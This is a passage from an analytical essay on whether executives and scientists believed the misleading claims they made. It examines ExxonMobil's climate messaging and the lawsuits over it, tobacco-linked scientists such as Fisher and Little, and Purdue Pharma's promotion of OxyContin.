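The 1988 memo is weaker evidence of insincerity than it seems. Its plan to emphasise uncertainty shows that the company chose its message for effect, but its author could have believed the uncertainty was real, and in 1988 much of it was. The claims about global cooling are harder to excuse. In 1997 Raymond told an audience that some of the people predicting warming had predicted a new ice age in the 1970s. This may have been literally true, since about 14% of the peer-reviewed papers on the subject between 1965 and 1977 anticipated cooling. But most predicted warming, as had Exxon's own scientist when he briefed the Management Committee. If Raymond knew that, he was paltering, which means using true statements to mislead.

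A company's plans for its own operations are usually better evidence of what it believes than its press releases. *New documents show just how much Exxon knew* (Regunberg, 2026) describes a 1992 paper on oil operations in the Beaufort Sea, north of Alaska and Canada. The paper forecast a much thinner ice sheet and concluded that drilling would become "easier and less costly" if the ice shrank as predicted. This evidence resembles the Canadian advisers' investment accounts, except that the advisers had spent their money. A prudent company might study what thinner ice would mean while doubting that the ice would thin. Proof that Exxon bought leases or redesigned platforms because of the forecast would be far stronger evidence.

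The clearest sign of deception comes from ExxonMobil's heavy advertising of its work on fuel from algae. A 2018 press release presented the fuel as a workable answer to climate change that would soon be produced on a large scale. Joseph Weissman, a company scientist who worked on the programme, later testified that all the clauses in one such statement were "patently false" and added, "I told them so." If his account is right, someone who knew the subject told the people responsible for the statement that it was wrong. Regunberg advocates for the lawsuits, and state lawyers chose which testimony to quote, so other witnesses may remember the exchange differently. The testimony is also about fuel research, so it is not evidence of whether Raymond believed in global warming.

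### ExxonMobil's replies

ExxonMobil first responded that its critics had relied on "deliberately cherry-picked statements", and it invited people to read all the documents and make up their own minds. The 2017 study then coded every relevant paper that the company had released or journalists had found. Counting the whole collection answers the charge of selective quotation well, though the count left out any documents that were still undisclosed.

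ExxonMobil also pointed to more than 50 peer-reviewed articles by its scientists as evidence that it had hidden nothing. It is largely right about this, and the popular picture of a secret forecast is misleading. The 1985 paper that scored 99% was available in good libraries. But being open with climatologists does not excuse telling newspaper readers something different.

The third defence was that the science was still unsettled. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Pressure on Exxon Over Climate Change Intensifies With New Documents* quotes company spokesman Alan Jeffers as saying it was "not a credible thesis" that Exxon had definitive knowledge before the world's scientists. Jeffers was right about that. The 2023 study found that Exxon knew about as much as academic and government scientists did. This weaker claim is still damaging, because by the late 1990s those scientists were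 telling the public that people were warming the planet.

In a formal comment on the 2017 study, the ExxonMobil vice-president Vijay Swarup objected that it covered under 3% of the available advertorials and conflated Exxon and Mobil, which were separate companies. The distinction matters because Mobil placed the early advertisements, while the early forecasts came from Exxon. Supran and Oreskes (2020), in *Reply to Comment on 'Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)'*, answered that at most 4% of the advertorials took any position on climate change. They had since examined 1,448 advertisements and found that each company had separately misled the public. They also cited a 1983 Mobil report, which estimated that doubled carbon dioxide might warm the planet by 1.7 to 3.3°C and warned that public alarm could bring restrictions on fossil fuels. Mobil therefore knew of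 the danger to both the climate and its business, though the report fairly described the science as uncertain.

Each side has accused the other of a conflict of interest. Swarup relied on an academic's critical review without disclosing that ExxonMobil had paid for it. Supran and Oreskes received a grant from the Rockefeller Family Fund for the original study, have advised on some of the lawsuits, and have supported campaigns for investors to sell their oil shares. Their conclusions might be biased as a result, but they published their methods, and anyone can repeat their count of the documents.

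### Why New York lost, and the suits still open

The one climate case against ExxonMobil to reach a full trial was about accounting. The company told investors that its planning allowed for a cost on carbon emissions that would rise to $80 a ton in rich countries by 2040. In a filing reported by Fortune (2017), New York's attorney general alleged that the company had used lower figures internally. After the trial ended in November 2019, ExxonMobil's lawyers told a federal court that the state had promised to expose "a longstanding fraudulent scheme".

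Justice Barry Ostrager ruled for the company that December. He accepted that it had used one figure to estimate how climate policy would reduce world demand for oil and gas, and another to estimate what emissions would cost its own projects. He found that the state had not shown that any reasonable investor would have been misled, and it had called no investor who claimed to have been. Intent did not decide the outcome, because New York dropped its ordinary fraud claims at the end of the trial and relied on the Martin Act, a state securities law that did not require it to prove intent to deceive. Ostrager called the suit "a securities fraud case, not a climate change case", and he did not rule on whether the company had misled the public about global warming.

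Other governments have sued over that question, and many of their cases now depend on the US Supreme Court. Boulder, Colorado, sued ExxonMobil and the Canadian company Suncor in 2018 for the local costs of climate change, and the Colorado Supreme Court refused to dismiss the case. The companies argue that federal law bars such state-law claims, and *Supreme Court hears Boulder climate case* (Thakore and Kim, 2026) reports that the Trump administration supports them. The justices heard the case on 5 October 2026 and had not ruled by early December. *Supreme Court Weighs Landmark Climate Deception Case Against Oil Companies* (Kusnetz, 2026) reports that their decision could determine whether more than two dozen similar suits go ahead. The justices are deciding whether state courts may hear these claims, so even a win for the companies would not settle whether anyone lied.

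Meanwhile, some of the state cases have moved forward. In April 2025 a District of Columbia court refused to dismiss the District's consumer protection claims against ExxonMobil. The Climate Litigation Database records a finding in the same case that a statement can be unlawfully misleading without being false, which would cover paltering. Law360's *Exxon, Chevron Can't Exit Climate Suit Over Wash. Heat Death* reports that in July 2026 a Washington state judge allowed the family of Juliana Leon, who died in a 2021 heatwave, to proceed against ExxonMobil, Chevron and others.

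The most likely source of evidence about what individual speakers believed is the lawsuit Massachusetts filed against ExxonMobil in 2019 for deceiving consumers and investors. The company argued that it had made its statements to influence policymakers and the public, and that a state law protecting such speech barred the suit. According to Climate Litigation Database's *Commonwealth v. Exxon Mobil Corp*, the state's highest court rejected this argument in 2022, ruling that the law does not apply to suits by the attorney general. The case is now in discovery, which has already produced the algae testimony and the Beaufort Sea paper. The state wants to question company witnesses under oath on hundreds of topics, some going back nearly 50 years. ExxonMobil has asked the judge to narrow the list, and Manganis (2026), in *Exxon Rips Mass. AG For Greenwash 'Fishing Expedition'*, reports that it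 objects to the scale of the questioning.

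## Scientists who disputed the dangers of smoking and climate change

Tobacco and oil executives could point to eminent scientists who shared their doubts, and some of those scientists took the industries' money. The evidence that they lied for pay is weak for most of the well-known ones, because they had other strong reasons for their views and often held them before any payment. But a company can still mislead the public through sincere scientists if it funds and publicises only those who agree with it.

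### Ronald Fisher's genetic hypothesis

Ronald Fisher was a founder of modern statistics and a distinguished geneticist. He had taught agricultural researchers to assign treatments to their plots at random, so that differences in soil could not explain both which plots got fertiliser and which grew better crops. Researchers could not randomly assign people to smoke, so Fisher regarded the link between smoking and lung cancer as an unexplained correlation. In *Cigarettes, Cancer, and Statistics* (1958), he suggested that the early stages of cancer might irritate the lungs and make people want to smoke. He thought it more likely that a person's genes caused both the smoking and the cancer.

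This requires genes to make the same people prone to both smoking and lung cancer. Fisher had decent evidence that genes influence smoking. His pamphlet *Smoking. The Cancer Controversy* (1959) reprinted German data on male twins: 12 of 51 identical pairs had distinctly different smoking habits, compared with 16 of 31 non-identical pairs. A critic replied that identical twins copy each other. Fisher answered this well in *Cancer and Smoking* (1958) with British data, mostly on women. Smoking habits differed in only 4 of 27 pairs of identical twins separated at or soon after birth, and in 5 of 26 pairs raised together. But his evidence linking the same genes to lung cancer was little more than the fact that different strains of mice get cancer at different rates.

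In 1959 Jerome Cornfield, a statistician at the US National Cancer Institute, and five colleagues pointed out how strong the hidden cause would have to be. Suppose that smoking is harmless and that a gene multiplies the risk of lung cancer by r. If a share p of smokers and a smaller share q of non-smokers carry the gene, then:

smokers' risk ÷ non-smokers' risk = (1 + p(r − 1)) ÷ (1 + q(r − 1))

However large r is, this ratio can't exceed p ÷ q. The Surgeon General's 1964 report put the average smoker's risk at nine to ten times a non-smoker's, so the gene would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers. If 10% of non-smokers carried it, at least 90% of smokers would have to, and if 12% of non-smokers did, the explanation would be impossible. *Written Direct*, Brandt's testimony as a historian for the government in its case against the tobacco companies, quotes the group's remark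 that nobody had found or suggested any such agent.

Genes also change too slowly to explain the rise in lung cancer. Brandt notes that the disease was virtually unknown as a cause of death in 1900, but killed an estimated 4,000 Americans in 1935 and nearly three times as many a decade later. According to *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology*, this trend led researchers to reject Fisher's hypothesis in the 1950s. In *Alleged Dangers of Cigarette-Smoking* (1957), Fisher conceded that genes could not explain the increase, but argued that smoking couldn't either, because lung cancer was rising faster in men while smoking had grown far more among women.

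Fisher had overlooked how long lung cancer takes to develop. Peto (1976), in a review of *The Biology of Cancer*, explains that cigarette smoking was rare among men until the First World War and among women until thirty years later. The risk rises with the fourth or fifth power of the time since a person started, so someone who has smoked for forty years has 16 to 32 times the risk of someone who has smoked for twenty. Few women in the 1950s had smoked long enough to be at high risk. Fisher also assumed that men's smoking had barely changed in fifty years, which was wrong about cigarettes, and he himself had insisted that cigarettes were different from pipes and cigars.

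The book under review was by a late defender of the genetic hypothesis. Burch (1977), in a letter also headed *The Biology of Cancer*, replied that recorded death rates from lung cancer had risen at about the same time in both sexes, even though women had started smoking later. Better diagnosis could explain this, but it does not explain why the rise was so much larger in men. In 1996 researchers finally published a study of identical twins of whom only one smoked, and found more lung cancer among the smokers.

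### Fisher's point about inhaling

Fisher's other argument used Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill's own data. They had asked hospital patients whether they inhaled, and Fisher (1959) published the counts in *Inhaling*. About 62% of the male smokers with lung cancer inhaled, compared with 68% of the male smokers with other illnesses. If inhalers had been as likely to have cancer as non-inhalers who smoked the same amount, about 445 of the cancer patients would have been inhalers, but only 399 were. Fisher calculated that chance would rarely produce so large a difference. He asked why the authorities had not announced that inhaling protects people.

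The anomaly was real, and by Fisher's account Doll and Hill had handled it badly. They supposed that the patients had misunderstood the question about inhaling, and then did not ask it when they surveyed some 40,000 doctors. But the anomaly concerned a modest difference among smokers and did not cast doubt on the far larger difference between smokers and non-smokers. Hansard (1959), the record of the British parliament, reports the health minister's answer that cigarette smokers were very much more likely to die of lung cancer whether or not they inhaled. Smokers who say they don't inhale still get some smoke in their airways. Fisher was wrong to treat a problem with one simple account of how smoke causes cancer as a reason to doubt that it does.

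### Whether Fisher believed it

Brandt testified that the industry broadcast Fisher's criticisms and that Fisher "ultimately" went to work for it as a paid consultant. The dates suggest that Fisher was a consultant almost from the start of his public campaign. His first letter to the *British Medical Journal* on the subject appeared on 6 July 1957. Two days later, a minister described him as one of the scientific consultants to the Tobacco Manufacturers' Standing Committee, the British industry's research body (Hansard, 1957).

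His insistence on random assignment and his interest in genetics were both decades older than that. Stolley, in *When Genius Errs*, thinks the consultancy may have influenced him, but also notes that he smoked. His smoking is some evidence of sincerity, like the Canadian financial advisers' investments in the funds they recommended. It is weaker evidence, because smoking is hard to give up and a smoker has his own reasons for wanting it to be safe.

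Gelman (2022, *How can a top scientist be so confidently wrong?*) reports that Robert Proctor, a historian who has worked extensively on the tobacco industry's papers, suspects Fisher was naive and did not spread misinformation on purpose. This seems right. Fisher wrote in 1957 that about five years earlier he had thought there was a good case for further investigation, and he still thought so after much of that investigation had been done. He seems to have stated his views with little or no deception, even though they were far from what the evidence supported.

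### Joseph Berkson and Clarence Cook Little

In 1946, before the smoking studies appeared, Joseph Berkson, who ran the statistics unit at the Mayo Clinic, described how studying only hospital patients can create a false link between two conditions, an error now named after him. The early smoking studies did use hospital patients. Later studies avoided this and found the same thing, but Berkson still objected that smoking seemed to be linked to too many different diseases, which suggested to him that something was wrong with the data. Cornfield's group answered that the Great Fog of London in 1952 had also raised deaths from several causes, and that it would be odd if the hundreds of chemicals in smoke all had the same effect.

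SourceWatch's *Joseph Berkson* lists him as receiving a grant from the Council for Tobacco Research. The industry's research committee took that name only in 1964, so the grant came years after his first objections. In 1958 three scientists from British tobacco companies toured the United States and met the research directors of the big American manufacturers. They reported privately that, with one exception, the people they had met believed smoking caused lung cancer. Apparently only Berkson still doubted the statistical evidence, and "his reasoning is nowhere thought to be sound". The industry continued to publicise him. Berkson was probably sincere, but companies whose own researchers had dismissed his argument could not honestly present him as one side of an even debate.

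The tobacco companies paid Clarence Cook Little, but they hardly needed to corrupt him, because his views already suited them. Little was a biologist who had founded a well-known laboratory and been president of two universities. In 1954 he became scientific director of the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, which the companies had announced in their Frank Statement. Executives from Hill & Knowlton, the companies' public relations firm, helped choose him. He had spent his career studying inherited susceptibility to disease, and on his appointment he told reporters that he was "an ultraconservative about cause and effect relationships". *The Parrot and the Igloo Notes* quotes him in a booklet of the same year, *Smoke Without Fear*, as claiming that if smoke were a sure-fire cause of cancer, "we'd all have had it long ago".

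In *A Brief Review of the Smoking-Lung Cancer Theory*, a speech to a cancer association in Rochester, New York, Little (1960) raised some fair questions. Americans smoked 30% more cigarettes per head than the British but had less than half the lung cancer death rate of England and Wales. Laboratory animals that inhaled smoke had not developed lung cancer. But he did not hold other theories to the same standard. He dismissed the statistical case against cigarettes as no proof of cause and effect, then called it "certainly worthy of further study" that lung cancer had risen as deaths from respiratory infections fell. Elsewhere he recommended tobacco as a good therapy for nervous people, apparently without evidence. Both motivated reasoners and hired advocates apply this kind of double standard.

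In the same speech, Little said that nobody had found any substance in tobacco smoke known to cause cancer in humans. Chemists at R.J. Reynolds had isolated benzpyrene, a potent carcinogen in animals, from the smoke of Camels by 1956, and outside researchers had published the same finding a year before he spoke. His statement was defensible because it was limited to humans. If he limited it for that reason, he was paltering. Yet the companies seem to have wanted to shield him. A lawyer for the Tobacco Institute, their lobbying body, wrote that they had created it partly to keep Little "inviolate and untainted in his ivory tower", because their lawyers wanted him as a possible witness. This suggests that he was not an accomplice, although a careful lawyer might also want an accomplice to look respectable.

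### Frederick Seitz and Willie Soon

Frederick Seitz, a physicist and former president of the US National Academy of Sciences, earned far more from the tobacco industry but did not dispute the dangers of smoking on its behalf. According to SourceWatch's *Frederick Seitz*, he first signed a contract with R.J. Reynolds in 1976, and a 2006 article in *Vanity Fair* put his total earnings at about $585,000. He helped the company distribute roughly $45 million for medical research. "They didn't want us looking at the health effects of cigarette smoking," he told the magazine. The company used the programme to claim that the evidence on those effects was inconclusive.

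This was large-scale strategic ignorance, though Seitz was candid about it afterwards. *The Parrot and the Igloo Notes* also records his remark, from the same article, "I'll leave that to the philosophers and priests." He later became a prominent critic of climate science, which a cigarette company's money does not obviously explain. In 1996, in the *Wall Street Journal*, he accused the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change of a "major deception."

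Willie Soon, a researcher at the Harvard-Smithsonian Center for Astrophysics, argues that changes in the sun explain much of the recent warming. In February 2015 the *New York Times*, using documents that Greenpeace had obtained under freedom of information law, reported that he had received more than $1.2 million from fossil fuel interests over about a decade. At least 11 of his papers since 2008 had not disclosed this. In correspondence with his funders he called his papers "deliverables".

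The word sounds worse than it is, because grant contracts often use it and a scientist can promise to deliver a paper without promising a particular conclusion. Soon had been publishing on the sun and climate since the 1990s, before the payments in those documents, and he replied that money had never motivated his research. The non-disclosure is harder to excuse, because readers who knew who had paid could have taken that into account.

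### Explanations other than money

The best-known account of these scientists is *Merchants of Doubt*, a 2010 book by the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway. They argue that Seitz, his fellow physicist Fred Singer and a few others had made their careers in Cold War science and came to see environmental regulation as a step towards socialism. Payments from a single industry could not explain why the same men turned up in disputes about tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and the climate, mostly outside their own fields, but this political motive does. It doesn't settle whether they were sincere. Someone who thinks regulation leads to tyranny might therefore doubt the evidence that it is needed, or might accept the evidence privately and deny it in public to prevent regulation.

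Some historical work disputes parts of this account. Oreskes and Conway accuse another physicist, William Nierenberg, of using his position as chairman to play down the danger in a 1983 National Academy of Sciences report on climate change. In a 2010 article in *Historical Studies in the Natural Sciences*, Nicolas Nierenberg and two co-authors replied that the report reflected what its committee and most experts then thought. Nicolas is William's son, so he has a stake of his own, but other historians can check the committee's papers. In *The Policy Response to the Smoking and Lung Cancer Connection*, which covers Britain in the 1950s and 1960s, Berridge argues that the familiar story of denial and delay needs modifying, and that the industry and the financial importance of tobacco only partly shaped the first official response. If so, some of the delay would have happened even if no one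 had spread doubt about the science.

Politics explains part of Fisher's behaviour too. He was very conservative, and he objected to governments using public money to plant fear in the minds of "perhaps a hundred million smokers". Politics explains Berkson's behaviour less well, because his objections were technical and grew out of his earlier work.

Fisher's stubbornness may have come partly from his career. He had often been right when other statisticians were wrong, which would have made it harder for him to notice when he was mistaken. Gelman writes that brilliance limits how well a person can reason but does not prevent them from reasoning badly. He also cites Stolley's suggestion that Fisher, newly retired and with little to do, enjoyed the attention his lectures on smoking brought him. Honest error explains Fisher's doubts in 1952, but not years of mistakes that all favoured cigarettes.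 Still, it is hard to identify anything he wrote only because of the consultancy.

### How a company can mislead through honest scientists

In 1954 the Tobacco Industry Research Committee sent nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policymakers a pamphlet that emphasised favourable research, much of it by independent scientists. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) calls this selective sharing and uses a mathematical model to show how it works.

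In the model, a group of scientists compares a familiar option, which succeeds half the time, with a new one that is slightly better. Each scientist starts with some degree of belief that the new option is better. In each round, the scientists who think it is better test it a fixed number of times and share the results with their colleagues, and everyone updates their beliefs by Bayes' rule. Policymakers run no tests and learn from the scientists they hear. A propagandist reads all the results and, without faking any, passes on to the policymakers only those in which the new option happened to do badly. The scientists can then agree that the new option is better while the policymakers become confident that it is not.

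Suppose ten honest teams study whether a product is dangerous. If it is dangerous, each study has a 70% chance of finding harm, and if it is safe, each has a 30% chance of finding harm by mistake. The product is in fact dangerous, and seven teams report harm while three do not. A regulator starts out thinking danger and safety equally likely. Each report of harm multiplies her odds of danger by 7/3, and each report of no harm multiplies them by 3/7. The manufacturer sends her the three studies that reported no harm.

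| What the regulator reads | Odds that the product is dangerous | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| All ten studies | About 30 to 1 | 97% |
| Only the manufacturer's three | About 1 to 13 | 7% |
| Those three and two that found harm | 3 to 7 | 30% |

None of the ten teams has said anything false, and the manufacturer has accurately quoted the three studies it sent her. If it left out the other seven to mislead her, that is strategic misrepresentation. But its executives would have sent her the same three in good faith if they had persuaded themselves that the other seven were badly done.

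Sending a regulator only the favourable studies works best when studies are small, because small studies are more likely to miss a real harm. If each study had a 95% chance of detecting the harm, ten studies would produce an average of 0.5 favourable results, and the manufacturer might have nothing to send. A hundred small studies would produce about thirty favourable results. The tactic works less well on a regulator who hears from many scientists directly, and it fails completely on one who reads every study.

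Even someone who reads every study can be misled if a company influences which studies exist. Holman and Bruner, in *Experimentation by industrial selection*, argue that industry funding can bias a whole field without corrupting anyone in it. Their model starts with scientists who honestly prefer different methods, some of which tend to make the company's product look good. The company funds the scientists who use those methods, which lets them produce more results. Because universities reward productive researchers, the favorable methods spread. The paper's historical example is a class of heart drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats. Manufacturers supported researchers who took this effect as a sign that the drugs saved lives, until a large trial found that the drugs were killing patients.

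Suppose the three teams that found no harm did so because their method tends to miss it. The manufacturer pays for each of them to run five studies a year, while the other seven teams run one each, so 15 of the year's 22 studies find no harm. A regulator who reads all 22 and trusts each as much as before will put the probability of danger at about 0.1%. An independent funder who gives grants to the most productive teams would make this worse, because the manufacturer's money has made these three teams the most productive.

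## Purdue Pharma and the mixture of deceit and belief about OxyContin

Purdue Pharma, an American drug company owned by members of the Sackler family, began selling OxyContin in 1996. The tablets release the opioid oxycodone over about twelve hours. An affiliated company pleaded guilty in 2007 to marketing the drug with intent to defraud or mislead, and Purdue pleaded guilty to other felonies in 2020. But some of what its sales representatives told doctors came from pain specialists who believed it, and Purdue's executives may at first have believed some of it too. Their reassurances became harder to defend as warnings reached them in the late 1990s.

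### The doctors who thought oxycodone was weaker than morphine

Oxycodone is about twice as potent as morphine, but in the 1990s many doctors thought it was weaker. ProPublica obtained emails from May 1997 in which Michael Friedman, Purdue's head of sales and marketing, discussed this mistake with Richard Sackler, a son of one of the company's founders. Friedman wrote that it would be "extremely dangerous" so early in the product's life to make doctors think the drug was as strong as morphine, and that he did not plan to correct them. "I agree with you," Sackler replied. A few days later another manager, Michael Cullen, told Sackler that doctors were using OxyContin much earlier for non-cancer pain because they thought it was weaker than morphine, and that Purdue should be careful not to change that perception in its promotional material. Sackler answered that Cullen had the issue "well in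 hand".

These men misled doctors on purpose by planning the company's promotion around a mistake they knew doctors were making, although keeping quiet about it is not lying under the traditional definition.

Sackler gave a different explanation in 2015, when he testified that "stronger" had meant "more threatening, more frightening", and that Purdue only wanted to spare OxyContin the stigma of morphine, which people associated with dying. Purdue added that the drug's label made its potency clear. That is a fair point, but the emails show that the managers knew many doctors had the wrong impression anyway. Sackler's reading also fits badly with the *Agreed Statement of Facts* (2007), which the company signed as part of its first guilty plea. It calls the doctors' view "incorrect", which would make little sense if they had merely found oxycodone less frightening than morphine.

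### The theory that slow release would deter abuse

The claim that OxyContin was less open to abuse started as a plausible guess. When the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the drug in December 1995, it let Purdue state on the label that delayed absorption "is believed to reduce the abuse liability of a drug". *Origins of an Epidemic* (Meier, 2018) reports that the FDA relied on a theory that drug abusers preferred painkillers that gave a quicker hit, not on clinical trials. An internal Purdue report from 1995 called the FDA's decision "so valuable" that it could serve as OxyContin's main selling tool.

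Crushing a tablet defeats the slow release, which is an obvious weakness in the theory. Purdue's study showed that someone who crushed a 10 mg tablet, stirred it in water and drew the solution through cotton into a syringe could recover about 68% of the oxycodone. That is 6.8 mg, more than a 5 mg dose of the ordinary immediate-release drug. The company still taught its representatives that the oxycodone was harder to extract. The *Agreed Statement of Facts* does not date the study, so it does not show what anyone knew in 1995.

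Believing OxyContin's label would not have justified much of Purdue's sales pitch. Sales representatives told doctors that the drug did not cause a "buzz" and could help them "weed out" addicts. Purdue had no clinical study showing that OxyContin was less addictive than other painkillers, and an FDA medical reviewer had written, "I would not allow a 'better' claim."

The company's treatment of one graph looks worse. In October 1995 Purdue sent the FDA draft advertising with the claim that OxyContin produced "fewer 'peaks and valleys'" in the blood than immediate-release oxycodone. The FDA suggested plotting the blood levels of both drugs so that readers could judge for themselves, and Purdue replied in January 1996 that it had deleted the claim. In December 1998 a pharmacist whom Purdue had hired to help train its district sales managers made the claim again, using a different graph in place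 of the real trial data. From about 1999 the company let some new representatives draw their own graphs. Anyone who sincerely thought that the blood levels supported the claim could have shown the trial data. The representatives may well have believed the graphs, since their employer had taught them the argument.

### What reached the executives before 2000

Friedman, Howard Udell (the general counsel) and Paul Goldenheim (the medical director) maintained that they learned of OxyContin's growing abuse only in early 2000, when the US attorney in Maine issued an alert. Goldenheim testified in 2001 that the company "did not hear of any particular problem" until the drug had been on sale for four years. Federal prosecutors in Virginia disagreed, and in 2006, after a four-year investigation, they set out their evidence in a confidential 120-page report. Most of the warnings below come from Meier's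 account of that report. The one from Merck Medco, a large manager of prescription drug benefits, comes from Axios' *New court documents show former Purdue Pharma chief's role in marketing OxyContin* (2019). MS Contin was Purdue's older slow-release morphine tablet.

| Date | Warning | Who received it |
|---|---|---|
| May 1996 | A journal article on how drug abusers extracted morphine from MS Contin to inject it | Richard Sackler and Udell |
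| 1997 | Merck Medco cautions doctors that chronic pain patients could abuse OxyContin | Richard Sackler, who proposed a "convincing presentation" in reply |
| March 1998 | Newspaper articles on the abuse of MS Contin in Vancouver | Seven members of the Sackler family, in a memo from Udell |
| 1998 | A Canadian study finds that an MS Contin tablet costing $1 at a pharmacy sold for up to $40 on the street | Purdue, which did not send it to the FDA or tell its representatives |
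| 1997–1999 | The words "street value", "crush" or "snort" appear in 117 notes of sales visits | Purdue's sales organisation |
| 1999 | Users of internet chat rooms describe snorting OxyContin | Richard Sackler, then president |
| Late 1999 | After the arrest of a doctor in Florida, a Purdue executive suggests a crisis plan | Friedman, who thought it unnecessary |

Several of these warnings were about MS Contin, and a Purdue spokesman told Meier that people already knew morphine could be abused. This is a weak answer because the label's theory was about slow release in general, and MS Contin was the closest thing to a test of it. Brian Goldman, a Canadian doctor and then a paid speaker for Purdue, wrote in an editorial on the 1998 study that it "should ring alarm bells". A sales official later told a grand jury that Purdue had given him an older survey to show doctors, which found that abusers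 were not attracted to slow-release opioids.

An optimist could have dismissed each report as local, and 117 notes in three years is not many for a national sales force. Friedman seems to have reasoned this way when he turned down the crisis plan, writing that the Florida case was not "a repetitive pattern or something new". His behaviour is harder to excuse the following June, when Mark Alfonso, the vice-president of marketing, wrote that he had heard such news about MS Contin "all the time and from everywhere", and that some pharmacies would not stock it for fear of robbery. Friedman forwarded the email to Udell and asked, "You want all this chat on email?"

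The same claim about slow release could have been sincere in 1996 and dishonest by 1999, depending on who made it. By 1999, Udell and Richard Sackler had seen evidence against it for three years, while a new representative in Ohio might have seen none. Jim Speed, a representative in Florida, changed his mind when the local doctor was arrested, and wrote, "I feel like we have a credibility problem with our product."

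The prosecutors wanted to charge Friedman, Udell and Goldenheim with felonies. In *JUST UNSEALED*, Posner (2020) published a separate six-page memo of October 2006 that recommended charges of conspiracy, money laundering and fraud. Senior Justice Department officials refused, and the three men pleaded guilty to misdemeanours that required no proof of what they knew. In *Opinion and Order*, the judge, Jones, called the question of prison "a close one" but decided against it because the government had not proved that the men knew of the wrongdoing. He also rejected the suggestion that Purdue got a lenient deal because of politics. Because of the pleas, no jury has tested the prosecutors' report, which they wrote to persuade their superiors. Goldenheim's lawyer says that nobody concealed any abuse, but the most damaging sentences in the report are the executives' own words.

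### How the claim about withdrawal became a lie

The change is easiest to date for another claim, that patients on low doses could stop OxyContin suddenly without withdrawal symptoms. It came from a trial of 106 osteoarthritis patients, who stopped taking the drug for short periods. In January 1997 Purdue reported to the FDA that no investigator had recorded withdrawal syndrome during these breaks, although 28 patients had symptoms such as nervousness and insomnia. Returning pain can cause the same symptoms, so an honest reader could have accepted the report.

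In February 1999 a British affiliate sent Purdue a list of eight patients in the trial who might have had withdrawal symptoms. The affiliate said eight might be an overcount, but called the problem a concern. Purdue employees then helped write a journal article, published in March 2000, which concluded that patients taking less than 60 mg a day could stop without tapering. In May the company's medical staff reported at least three calls in two days about patients who couldn't stop without withdrawal symptoms. In June Purdue sent the article to its entire sales force as a selling aid.

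On 13 February 2001, some managers received a review of the trial records that identified eleven patients with possible withdrawal symptoms. An employee asked whether to write up the data or whether this would "add to the current negative press". The supervisor advised against doing so "at this point". Between the day of the review and the end of June, Purdue gave its representatives another 10,615 copies of the article.

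Someone who still thought the symptoms were pain returning could have published the review and argued for that interpretation. The employee asked about bad publicity, and nobody in the recorded exchange suggested that the review was wrong. Until 1999 the claim might have reflected only a bias gap, but by the spring of 2001 there was also a deception gap.

### The 1980 letter and the "less than 1%" figure

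Purdue also told doctors that fewer than 1% of pain patients became addicted. *Pain Therapy Guided by Purpose and Perspective* traces the figure to two studies. In the first, a 1980 letter to the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Jane Porter and Hershel Jick reported four cases of addiction among 11,882 hospital patients who had received opioids, or about one in 3,000. In the second, researchers found no addiction among 10,000 burn patients.

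These numbers may be right, but they do not apply to someone who takes OxyContin for back pain every day for a year, because Porter and Jick's patients were in hospital for short stays. David Juurlink, a drug safety researcher in Toronto, told CBS News that the hospital databases of the time could have missed cases that doctors discovered after patients went home. Estimates for long-term treatment are much higher and vary widely. *Pseudoaddiction* (Greene and Chambers, 2015) cites a review in which estimates ranged from 0 to 50%, and a study in which about 35% of long-term patients had met the criteria for an opioid use disorder at some time in their lives.

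Many doctors made the same mistake as Purdue. Juurlink's group found 608 citations of the letter by 2017, and 439 used it as evidence that addiction was rare. The Washington Times (2017) reports that 491 did not mention that the patients were in hospital. Most of the people who cited the letter presumably did not work for drug companies. In a *BMJ* editorial, Becker attributes the error partly to faulty reasoning and cognitive bias. A Purdue executive who had seen the figure in respectable journals could have believed it. But the letter is 101 words long, and a company building a sales campaign on it could have been expected to read it.

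### Pseudoaddiction

In 1989 David Weissman and J. David Haddox described a 17-year-old with leukaemia who had moaned, complained and asked for specific opioids before his next dose was due. They argued that he did this because his doctors were giving him too little morphine for his pain, not because he was addicted. They called this pseudoaddiction and recommended winning the patient's trust and treating his pain properly with opioids.

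They may have been right about that patient, but applied generally, the idea could lead doctors to treat a warning sign of addiction as a reason to prescribe more. Its supporters proposed to confirm the diagnosis by giving more opioids and seeing whether the behaviour stopped. But as Greene and Chambers point out, addicted people also stop seeking a drug, at least for a while, once they get it. A doctor who relied on this test could prescribe to an addicted patient for months without seeing any evidence that the diagnosis was wrong.

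Greene and Chambers searched the medical literature and found 224 articles that discussed pseudoaddiction, none of which had tested whether it existed. Only 18 added any argument of their own. Of these, 12 supported the idea, including all four that disclosed drug company funding. Across all 224 articles, 22 disclosed such funding, and Purdue was among the funders of nine of them.

The original paper listed no industry funding. Haddox later became a Purdue executive, so the company may have hired him partly because he already held a view that suited it. As an executive, he also suggested the crisis plan in 1999, which is some evidence that he was sincere.

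### Russell Portenoy's change of mind

Russell Portenoy, a New York pain specialist, was probably the most influential doctor to argue that opioids were safe for long-term pain. In 1986 he and Kathleen Foley published a study of 38 patients who had taken opioids long term. According to *The opioid epidemic*, it reported misuse in two of them, or 5%. With so few patients, the 95% confidence interval extends up to about 18%, so the study did not support a figure of less than 1%.

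Portenoy published this ten years before OxyContin went on sale, so Purdue's marketing did not create his opinion. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2012 that he had since formed financial ties to at least a dozen companies, most of them opioid manufacturers. He told the newspaper he supposed that, by the standards of 2012, he had taught misinformation. On its own, that admission would suggest that he was an honest expert who later realized he had been wrong.

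He revealed more in an earlier interview recorded by Physicians for Responsible Opioid Prescribing, a group of doctors critical of the drugs' wide use. He said that in his lectures he had cited Porter and Jick along with other material, "none of which represented real evidence", to make family doctors more comfortable with opioids. Because the main aim was to remove the stigma, he said, "we often left evidence behind."

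Portenoy seems to have sincerely believed that doctors were too afraid of opioids, while knowing that his evidence was weaker than he made it sound. Even if he believed his conclusion, he would have misled doctors in his audience about the research. He may have meant well, since some patients were in untreated pain. His later testimony against the manufacturers is less useful as evidence of what he had believed, because local governments agreed to drop their claims against him in exchange for it.

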